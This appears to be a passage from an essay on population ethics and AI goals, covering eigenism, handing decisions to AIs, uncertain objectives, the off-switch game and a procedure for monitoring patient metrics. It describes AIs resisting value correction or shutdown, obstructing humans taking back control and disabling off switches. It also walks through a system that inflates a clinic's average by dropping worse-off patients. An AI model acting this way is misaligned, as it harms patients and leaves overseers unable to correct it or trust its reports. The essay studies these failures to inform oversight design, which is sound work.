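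For a whole community, the pattern is its shared history, laws and relationships. Suppose 1,000 people at level 8 carry all of it, and 30% is generic, such as a common language. A million newcomers then arrive who share only the generic part and have lives at level 1. They end up with nearly all of the credit for that 30%, so the community's score falls from 8 to about

$$0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 1 = 5.9.$$

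Adding more newcomers hardly changes this, so even a vast number of barely good lives can't outweigh the original community. Hendrycks presents this as a way to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

The connection weights add up to 1 as long as somebody carries every part of the pattern, so the score is a weighted average. If the million newcomers are AIs at 100 instead of 1, the score rises to 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 100 = 35.6. It would fall to 30 if the humans disappeared, because nobody would carry their part of the pattern, so eigenism does give the community a reason to keep them alive. But like the ordinary average, the score can rise when some members are made much worse off. If the community could raise the AIs to 150 by cutting the humans to 1, the score would rise from 35.6 to 45.7.

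Hendrycks gives the example of a mayor who could sell Chicago's parks to pay for a supercomputer that feels intense euphoria. He argues that this would betray the city because the machine has no connection to it. This argument works only if the connection is exactly zero. An AI that has learned from human writing shares at least our languages and much of our general knowledge, and even with an overlap of 1%, the AI's well-being can outweigh the residents' if it is high enough.

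A variant in the paper's appendix handles the case better by giving extra weight to the worse off. If the formula uses $\ln(w + 1)$ in place of $w$, cutting the humans' well-being from 8 to 1 to raise the AIs' from 100 to 150 lowers the score from 2.92 to 1.99. The protection comes from this extra weight, which a designer could also use without eigenism.

Eigenism is also meant to make AI systems care about people. Hendrycks proposes that an AI should build up a long private history with particular humans, so that losing them would mean losing part of itself. He therefore treats personalisation and privacy as safety measures. He also predicts that very capable AIs will naturally come to care about connected well-being, but the paper doesn't prove this. An AI that has shared memories with someone might still value that person only as data.

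Even if weighting people's well-being by connection works as intended, it can harm strangers. If an AI gives its user a weight of 0.4 and each stranger 0.0004, one unit of well-being for the user outweighs one unit each for 999 strangers. The harm is similar to that of counting only users, because everyone else gets so little weight. A forum commenter also worries that people may share more with others of their own sex or race, so weighting by connection could justify discrimination.

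Hendrycks also argues that eigenism would make AIs less likely to resist being switched off. If 1,000 identical copies of an AI all have good lives and each counts as a separate individual, deleting 999 of them destroys 99.9% of their total well-being but leaves their average unchanged. An eigenist AI would also lose almost nothing, because its pattern survives in the last copy.

Hendrycks says that much early writing on AI risk treated AIs as egoists that would resist shutdown to avoid death. But the argument from $V(x) \geq V(x')$ applies just as well to a system with no interest in its own survival. Eigenism may even make the most important correction, changing an AI's values, harder. Hendrycks expects an eigenist AI to accept updates that add abilities but strongly resist those that fundamentally alter its core pattern. Its values are part of that pattern, so if developers found that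 they were wrong, the AI would have a further reason to resist correction.

### Handing decisions to AIs that reflect on morality

Bentham's Bulldog (Matthew Adelstein, according to Forethought, the research organisation behind the project) draws nearly the opposite lesson from population ethics. He argues that because the rules disagree so sharply, humans will probably choose badly, so they should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reason about morality and change their minds.

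Suppose resources can support either ten million minds with a well-being of 1 each or 10,000 minds with a well-being of 10 each. Under the total rule, the smaller population has a value of 100,000, which is 1% of the larger population's ten million. A critical-level rule set at 2 subtracts 2 from each mind's well-being, so the larger population scores −10 million and the smaller one 80,000. If the total rule is right, a system that follows the critical-level rule would lose 99% of the possible value. If the critical-level rule is right, a system that follows the total rule would do enormous harm. Bentham's Bulldog uses the 1% figure as a rough illustration of the stakes.

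The proposal requires people to have strong evidence before the handoff that the AIs aren't secretly pursuing other goals. The AIs should also be good at philosophy, have coherent preferences, and have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. If there are no moral facts to discover, they should follow a compromise in which each moral theory gets influence according to how many people would accept it after careful reflection. Humans could keep the solar system while the AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe.

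Such an AI wouldn't have the total or the average as a fixed goal, so it would avoid the simplest version of the problem. But good reasoning might still lead it to the total rule. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that humans probably wouldn't create an enormous population of barely good lives even if they learned they ought to, and counts this as a reason to take the decision away from them. Hendrycks thinks that if a theory could lead there, that is a reason to keep that theory away from power.

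The argument also includes a comparison between possible benefits to billions of digital minds and each human's loss of political power. If those minds will exist anyway and humans might mistreat them, the comparison matters under any rule that counts them. But if they will exist only because the AIs decide to create them, their numbers count this much only under the total rule or something close to it, and whether such a rule is right is part of what the AIs are supposed to work out.

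Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, rejects a permanent human veto, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison assumes that we can tell who has the better judgement. We can in chess because players win or lose, but there is no agreed way to check a moral judgement, especially one that most people find repugnant. Adelstein suggests asking professional philosophers to assess the AIs, and requiring AIs from several companies to agree before acting. But those AIs may have learned from much the same text and so share the same mistakes. In a discussion with Adelstein published by Forethought, Fin Moorhouse doubted that AIs would evaluate their own reasoning as well as the plan requires.

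If humans hand control to AIs early, Bentham's Bulldog would ideally include a legal process for humans to take it back. Humans would need that process most if the AIs had settled on the wrong values, but those values would give the AIs reason to obstruct it.

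## Supervising a system whose goal is disputed

People need to be able to change an AI system's goal if it is wrong, but they disagree about which goal is right and, given the state of population ethics, are unlikely to agree soon. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley proposes building that disagreement into the system. He argues that software used for high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as a program that allocates doctors' time or a risk score in a criminal court, should have an uncertain objective, which either leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked or assigns probabilities to rival rankings.

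### Two theorems about uncertain objectives

Suppose a system has to compare three populations:

| | People | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 8 | 80 | 8 |
| B | 10 at 9 and 1,000 at 1 | 1,090 | 1.08 |
| C | 1,010 at 2 | 2,020 | 2 |

As in the mere addition paradox, adding good lives makes B seem better than A, and evening out well-being makes C seem better than B. But many people would also say that A is better than C, so the three judgements form a cycle. The total rule rejects the claim that A is better than C, and the average rule rejects the claim that B is better than A. Arrhenius's six conditions lead to a longer cycle of the same kind.

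A system that avoids the cycle by leaving judgements open has to leave at least two of them open. If it leaves only A and C unranked, it still ranks C above B and B above A, so it has to rank C above A after all. The same is true of a cycle of any length, because the remaining judgements form a chain that settles the omitted one the opposite way.

The critical-range rule does this. With critical levels from 0 to 2, A has the lowest score of the three at one end of the range and the highest at the other, so the rule can't rank A against B or C. It ranks C above B because C scores higher at every level in the range. Eckersley says a similar theory by the philosopher John Broome appears to leave enough uncertainty.

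His other theorem covers a system that assigns probabilities to complete rankings when $n$ judgements form a cycle. No ranking can go in a circle, so each one violates at least one judgement. The $n$ probabilities of violation therefore add up to at least 1, and the largest must be at least $1/n$. With three judgements, the system can keep the largest probability to the minimum of a third by giving equal probability to the total rule's ranking (C, B, A), the average rule's ranking (A, C, B) and a third ranking (B, A, C).

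### Acting on a clear lead and otherwise asking

Eckersley suggests that a system could take the option most likely to be best if that option's probability of being best exceeds the second's by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person.

Suppose the system acts only if one option leads by a margin of 25 percentage points, and otherwise asks. It gives the total rule a probability of 50%, the average rule 30%, and a critical-level rule set at 2 the remaining 20%. Ten people have a well-being of 8, and the system can add fifty people at 6 or add nobody. The total and critical-level rules favour adding them and the average rule doesn't, so adding them leads by 70% to 30% and the system goes ahead. If the fifty would have a well-being of 1 instead, only the total rule favours adding them. Each option then has 50%, so the system asks.

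If the margin is too small, the system can go round in a loop without ever asking. A system that assigns a probability of one third to each of the three rankings above would ask if it saw A, B and C together, because each is equally likely to be best. If it sees them two at a time, one option always leads by 67% to 33%, which is more than the margin, so it would move from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. To rule out such a loop in a cycle of $n$ judgements, the margin has to be larger than $1 - 2/n$. That is 33 points for three judgements and 67 points for six. With six, the system would have to be more than 83% sure before acting on its own.

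Asking people doesn't remove the cycle if they hold the same three judgements. A supervisor who sees one pair at a time could approve every step of the loop. Eckersley points out that training a system on such answers doesn't help either. If the training produces a single score for each outcome, the score has to contradict some of the answers. Which answers it contradicts may depend on which questions came up most often. A system should therefore keep a record of earlier decisions and show the supervisor all the options together. She may still be torn, but she can see that her answers conflict.

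Frequent questions also wear people out, and a supervisor who approves everything adds no protection. Eckersley lists alternatives for a system that can't rank its options, such as doing nothing, choosing at random or searching for a clearly better option, and considers none of them ideal. Doing nothing can also cause harm. If a hospital's software can't rank two patients and gives the liver to neither, both may die.

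Eckersley also hopes that uncertainty would make a powerful system less dangerous. He offers two conjectures:

- Powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disable or disempower other agents.
- Powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't do so, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

He proves neither conjecture. His evidence for a link between moral certainty and domination includes the history of totalitarian politics, which is suggestive but doesn't show how software would behave. One reason to doubt the second conjecture is that a system unsure whether to maximise total or average well-being could do better on both by taking control of more resources. Uncertainty restrains it only if taking control would improve one measure but not the other, or if it expects to learn something by leaving people in charge.

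### Weighing the rules by credence

The margin rule depends on how likely each ranking is to be right but not on how much is at stake if it is. Suppose the system sees a 70% chance that a plan is slightly better than the alternative and a 30% chance that it is catastrophic. The plan leads by 40 percentage points, so the system carries it out.

A standard approach to moral uncertainty in philosophy is to treat doubts about ethics like doubts about facts. To evaluate an option, an agent multiplies the option's score under each rule by its credence in that rule (the probability it assigns to the rule being correct), then adds the results. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, call this sum the option's expected moral value.

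The sum makes sense only if the rules share a scale. In one of their examples, four people at level 50 have a total of 200 and sixteen people at 25 have a total of 400. With a credence of one half in each rule, moving from the smaller population to the larger one changes the expected value by

$$\tfrac12(25 - 50) + \tfrac12(400 - 200) = 87.5,$$

so the larger one wins. But multiplying every average by a million wouldn't change how the average rule ranks anything, and it would make the smaller population win. Somebody has to choose how many points of total well-being one point of average well-being is worth.

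One way to choose a common scale is to find a case where the rules agree and give it the same value under both. If one person among 1,000 gains a point of well-being, the total rises by 1 and the average by 0.001, and both rules count this as good. Multiplying the average by 1,000 gives the two gains the same value. Suppose the 1,000 people each have a well-being of 8, the system can create $n$ more people with a well-being of 6, and it gives 99% credence to the average rule and 1% to the total rule.

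| People created | Total rule's contribution | Average rule's contribution | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +60 | −990 | −930 |
| 32,000 | +1,920 | −1,920 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | +60,000 | −1,978 | +58,022 |

Above 32,000 new people, the system follows the total rule, although it is 99% sure that the rule is wrong. The average can fall only from 8 towards 6, so the loss under the average rule is limited, while the total rises with every person created. Greaves and Ord show that the total rule outweighs most of the other well-known rules in the same way, including those that level off as populations grow and those that count only present people. Any credence in the total rule above zero has this effect if the number of new people is large enough.

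They also ask whether realistic numbers are large enough for the total rule to prevail even when an agent has little credence in it. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people a century, and the present generation could cut the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its well-being. The total rule then favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a rule that counts only present people opposes it. An agent would make the sacrifice if its credence in the total rule was at least about 1% of its credence in the other.

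Critical-level rules are the exception, because their scores also grow without limit. An agent that splits its credence between several of them behaves as if it held one rule whose critical level is the credence-weighted average of theirs. For example, 40% credence in the total rule, which has a critical level of 0, and 10% in a rule with a critical level of 5 have the same effect as 50% in a rule with a critical level of 1. Adding a large number of lives then counts overwhelmingly in favour of an option if their well-being is above 1, and overwhelmingly against it if their well-being is below 1.

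The result depends on keeping the exchange rate fixed as the numbers grow. In another of Greaves and Ord's cases, an agent adds one person to larger and larger populations. The effect on the average shrinks towards zero, so the total rule determines the agent's choice. If the agent resets the rate at each population size so that both rules give the same value to helping one existing person, the average rule keeps its influence. Resetting the rate doesn't protect the average rule when the starting population is always the same size and the new people make it enormous, as in the table.

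An agent can also put the rules on a common scale by making the distance between the best and worst options the same under each rule. Rules with equal credence then have equal influence, but this method shares a fault with Hibbard's squeezed ratings, since a rule under which almost nothing is at stake counts as much as one under which an option is a disaster. Adding an extreme option to the list can also change how the agent ranks the others.

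Greaves and Ord think it is reasonable to respond by rejecting expected moral value, though they don't reject it themselves. They compare the extinction example to insuring a house against an unlikely fire, and think that nobody who knows the arguments should have a credence much below 1% in the total rule. If an AI system can create enormous numbers of minds, a designer who gives it even a little credence in the total rule has more or less made that rule its objective.

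### A parliament of rules

The simplest way to stop a rule from winning only because the numbers involved are large is to follow whichever rule has the highest credence. But the result depends on how one counts the rules. A system that gives the total rule 40% credence and the average rule 60% follows the average rule. If it instead splits that 60% equally among three versions of the average rule (over people alive now, over everyone who ever lives, and a sum of separate averages for each generation), it follows the total rule, because each version has only 20%.

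Bostrom (2009) proposed handling moral uncertainty with a parliament, a metaphor he didn't think was exactly correct. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) develop a version in which the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Delegates in the majority still have a reason to bargain with minorities, because they believe the minorities' options could otherwise win the lottery.

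Suppose 60 delegates represent the average rule and 40 represent the total rule. They have to divide some resources between improving existing lives and creating new ones, and each side rates the options from 0 to 10 on its own scale.

| Option | Average rule's rating | Total rule's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve existing lives only | 10 | 1 |
| Create new lives only | 1 | 10 |
| Split the resources | 7 | 7 |

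If each side votes for its favourite, the average rule's delegates expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 from the lottery and the total rule's delegates expect 4.6. Both sides prefer the split to the lottery. This holds even if the total rule's supporters claim that their points are worth a million times more than the other side's, because each side compares the options only by its own ratings. If the exchange rate were that high, maximising expected moral value would mean choosing the total rule's favourite.

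A parliament's votes can still go in circles. If the three rankings of A, B and C each have a third of the delegates and no deals are possible, two thirds vote for B over A, two thirds for C over B and two thirds for A over C. Newberry and Ord suggest that voting on many decisions together would reduce the problem and that settling everything at once would eliminate it, but nobody could work out what a vote on everything would decide. Newberry and Ord cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that methods for handling uncertainty must be reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, too timid, or inconsistent across choices.

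An AI system would also have to predict how imaginary delegates would bargain, and a supervisor would find the prediction hard to check. The number of delegates each view gets also depends on the credence assigned to it, so whoever sets the credences has most of the power.

### Fixed limits

In 1974 Nozick treated rights as constraints on what anyone may do to other people in pursuit of a goal, which differs from both weighing and bargaining. A system with fixed limits first discards every option that would, for example, kill someone or deceive its supervisors, however many happy minds the option would create. It then compares the scores of the remaining options.

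While the choice between total and average well-being is disputed, a useful limit would forbid a system from creating or removing individuals, or changing who is in its scope, without human approval. The remaining options contain the same number of individuals, so the system doesn't need to know which rule is right. This works well for a system that admits patients or runs digital minds, but badly for one that plans a region's water supply, because almost everything it does will change who is born.

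Limits also have to account for risk. An absolute ban on endangering life would stop ambulances from driving at all. If the designer instead allows a one-in-a-million risk of death per decision, a thousand decisions can add up to a risk of about one in a thousand. A system that maximises a score within its limits also has a reason to find actions they don't cover. Limits are therefore safest for actions that people can name in advance and would want to forbid whichever rule was right, such as disabling an off switch.

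### Why uncertainty can make a system defer

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a system would leave its off switch alone without being explicitly forbidden to disable it. In their game, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

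Suppose a planning system could change how a clinic books appointments. By its estimate, the change has an 80% chance of benefiting patients by 10 units and a 20% chance of harming them by 20. The clinic's manager knows which would happen.

| | If helpful (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the manager decide | +10 | 0 | 8 |

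Letting the manager decide is best because she will stop the change exactly when it is harmful. In general, if $U$ is the action's value to the human, a human who never makes mistakes turns it into the larger of $U$ and 0, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \geq \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0).$$

Deferring is never worse than the robot's best alternative, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that $U$ could be either positive or negative. The robot defers because the human's choice contains information that the robot lacks, so it doesn't need to value obedience. If it treated the switch as a random event, waiting could never be better than following its own best guess.

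The fixed goals that give a system a reason to resist correction don't have this feature, since a system certain of its goal has nothing to learn about it. The value of deferring also depends on how often the manager is wrong. If she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, deferring is worth $8 - 12e$, which is better than acting at once only if $e$ is below a third. If the system is instead 98% sure that the change is helpful, acting at once is worth 9.4 and deferring is worth $9.8 - 10.2e$, so the system defers only if the manager is wrong less than about 4% of the time.

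Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and suppose the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of deferring over the next best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C),$$

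where $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is very uncertain and the human responds strongly to how good the action is. The second is the expected cost of being overruled at random. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red button. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

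### When deference breaks down

A designer might try to keep a system deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the system is most useful to the human when its uncertainty is accurate, and the loss from exaggerating that uncertainty grows with the number of actions the system can choose from.

The opposite error, overconfidence, is easy to build in by accident. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a human's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that also estimated their uncertainty deferred in some cases, and even crude estimates led to decisions close to those from the most accurate method. The paper treats not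 deferring as disabling the off switch. That is a strong reading, because a system can act without asking and still let people stop it.

Benavoli and colleagues also consider what happens if communication carries a penalty. A robot that is certain about the human's preferences then never defers, even to someone who never makes mistakes, because asking incurs the penalty and can't change the robot's decision. Companies add such a penalty when they reward a system for bothering people less.

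A system can also become less deferential as it learns what people want, because it is less uncertain and has less reason to ask. In the original game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that another source could change the result. A robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know elsewhere and then decide for itself.

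The game assumes that the human's preferences determine what is best, so a press of the switch is good evidence that the action was bad. Suppose instead that the system is trying to find out whether the total or the average rule is morally correct. It is fairly sure that the total rule is, but its supervisor believes in the average rule. She will stop any plan to add lives that are good but below the average. The system can predict this before it asks, so her decision gives it no new evidence about whether the plan is good. It keeps its incentive to defer only if it is uncertain about something its supervisors can teach it, such as what they would approve of after thinking it over.

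Leaving the rival rules unweighted doesn't guarantee deference either. Benavoli and colleagues study a human with several goals that have no common scale, so the robot can rule out an option only if another is better in every respect. A robot that knows these goals exactly still has no reason to defer to a human who makes mistakes. If the robot is uncertain about the goals, whether it defers depends on the details. Benavoli and colleagues expect it to defer more often than a robot learning a single goal, because several goals are harder to learn, but they don't prove this.

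### What two developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI don't tell their models to maximise total or average well-being. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing and not just what they want at the moment, but as one consideration among many. It wants Claude to treat ethics as an open field of inquiry and to be uncertain about rival theories. It also sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. These limits restrict Claude's own actions and aren't goals for it to promote.

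Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may object, and may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to avoid being retrained or shut down. Anthropic doesn't want this priority to depend on Claude's doubts about its own judgement, so it is meant to hold even when Claude is confident that its supervisors are wrong. In the off-switch game, by contrast, deference comes entirely from doubt.

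OpenAI goes further in keeping well-being out of the objective. Under the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, models should consider OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity when interpreting the rules, but should never act solely to benefit humanity unless someone explicitly instructs them to. OpenAI says it worries that a very capable system might act on its own idea of what benefits humanity. The rules also forbid models from adopting self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals in themselves.

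Both companies therefore rely on something like fixed limits for correction and leave the theory of well-being open. This suits a dispute that nobody can settle, but a system may not learn a written rule in training, so people still have to check what it does.

### A monitoring procedure

The most common way for a system to raise its average score is to change who is counted, and a supervisor who sees only the average can miss this. The following procedure is for systems that affect a definite group of people, such as a clinic's patients or a service's users.

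1. **Fix the scope in advance.** Before the system starts, list the people whose well-being counts, and keep following them if they leave. The list should include everyone referred to the clinic, not just those it accepts.
2. **Report four figures together:** the total, the mean, the number of people counted and the mean for the worst-off group.
3. **Split any change in the mean** into changes in people's lives and the composition effect, which comes from people entering or leaving the group.
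4. **Decide beforehand what triggers a review,** and give somebody outside the team that runs the system the power to pause it.

Suppose a clinic has 90 patients with a well-being of 8 and 10 patients with a well-being of 2. An AI system that manages the patient list drops the 10 patients with the lower well-being, and without treatment they fall to 1.

| | Before | After, remaining patients | After, all 100 |
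|---|---|---|---|
| Number counted | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 740 | 720 | 730 |
| Mean | 7.4 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Mean of worst-off tenth | 2 | 8 | 1 |

If the clinic reports only its remaining patients, the mean rises from 7.4 to 8 and the well-being of the worst-off tenth appears to rise from 2 to 8, although nobody's life has improved. The fall in the total from 740 to 720 is a warning sign, but not a reliable one, because the total would have risen from 710 to 720 if the ten dropped patients had been at −1. Only the last column, which covers the original hundred patients, shows that the system has done harm. Similarly, the best evidence about surgeons' report cards came from figures for all heart-attack patients.

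To split a change in the mean, let $M_0$ and $M_1$ be the reported means before and after, and let $K_0$ and $K_1$ be the means of the people counted both times. Then

$$M_1 - M_0 = (K_1 - K_0) + (K_0 - M_0) + (M_1 - K_1).$$

The first bracket is the change in the lives of those who stayed. The second is the effect of people leaving and the third is the effect of people joining, and together they make up the composition effect. Here are three cases that start from the same hundred patients:

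| | Change in mean | Change in lives | Effect of leavers | Effect of joiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten dropped, others unchanged | +0.60 | 0 | +0.60 | 0 |
| Ten dropped, others fall to 7.8 | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.60 | 0 |
| Nobody dropped, everyone improves, 50 join at 5 | −0.61 | +0.28 | 0 | −0.89 |

In the second case, the mean rises although every remaining patient is worse off. In the third, the 90 patients rise to 8.2 and the ten rise to 3, but the clinic's mean falls from 7.4 to 6.79 because it also takes on fifty people who are less well than most of its patients. A supervisor who judged the system by the mean would penalise it for helping more people. A composition effect is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove manipulation.

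The split doesn't show whether the system caused the changes. The fifty newcomers might have recovered to 5 without it, and a flu season could lower everyone's score. Where possible, the supervisor should compare the clinic with similar ones that don't use the system, or introduce it at some sites before others. Small groups also give noisy results. If a person's answer typically moves by two points between surveys for no lasting reason, the average for ten people will typically move by about 0.6 and the average for a hundred by about 0.2. A trigger of half a point for the worst-off ten would therefore cause many false alarms, so the supervisor may need to follow more people or wait for several surveys.

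Someone other than the system has to collect the data, because a system that can edit the list or choose when to ask the questions can alter every figure in the report. Monitoring finds harm only after it has happened, which may be acceptable for a booking system, whose mistakes people can usually reverse within weeks. But a system whose decisions could end lives, or create many new ones, needs a person's approval before it acts.
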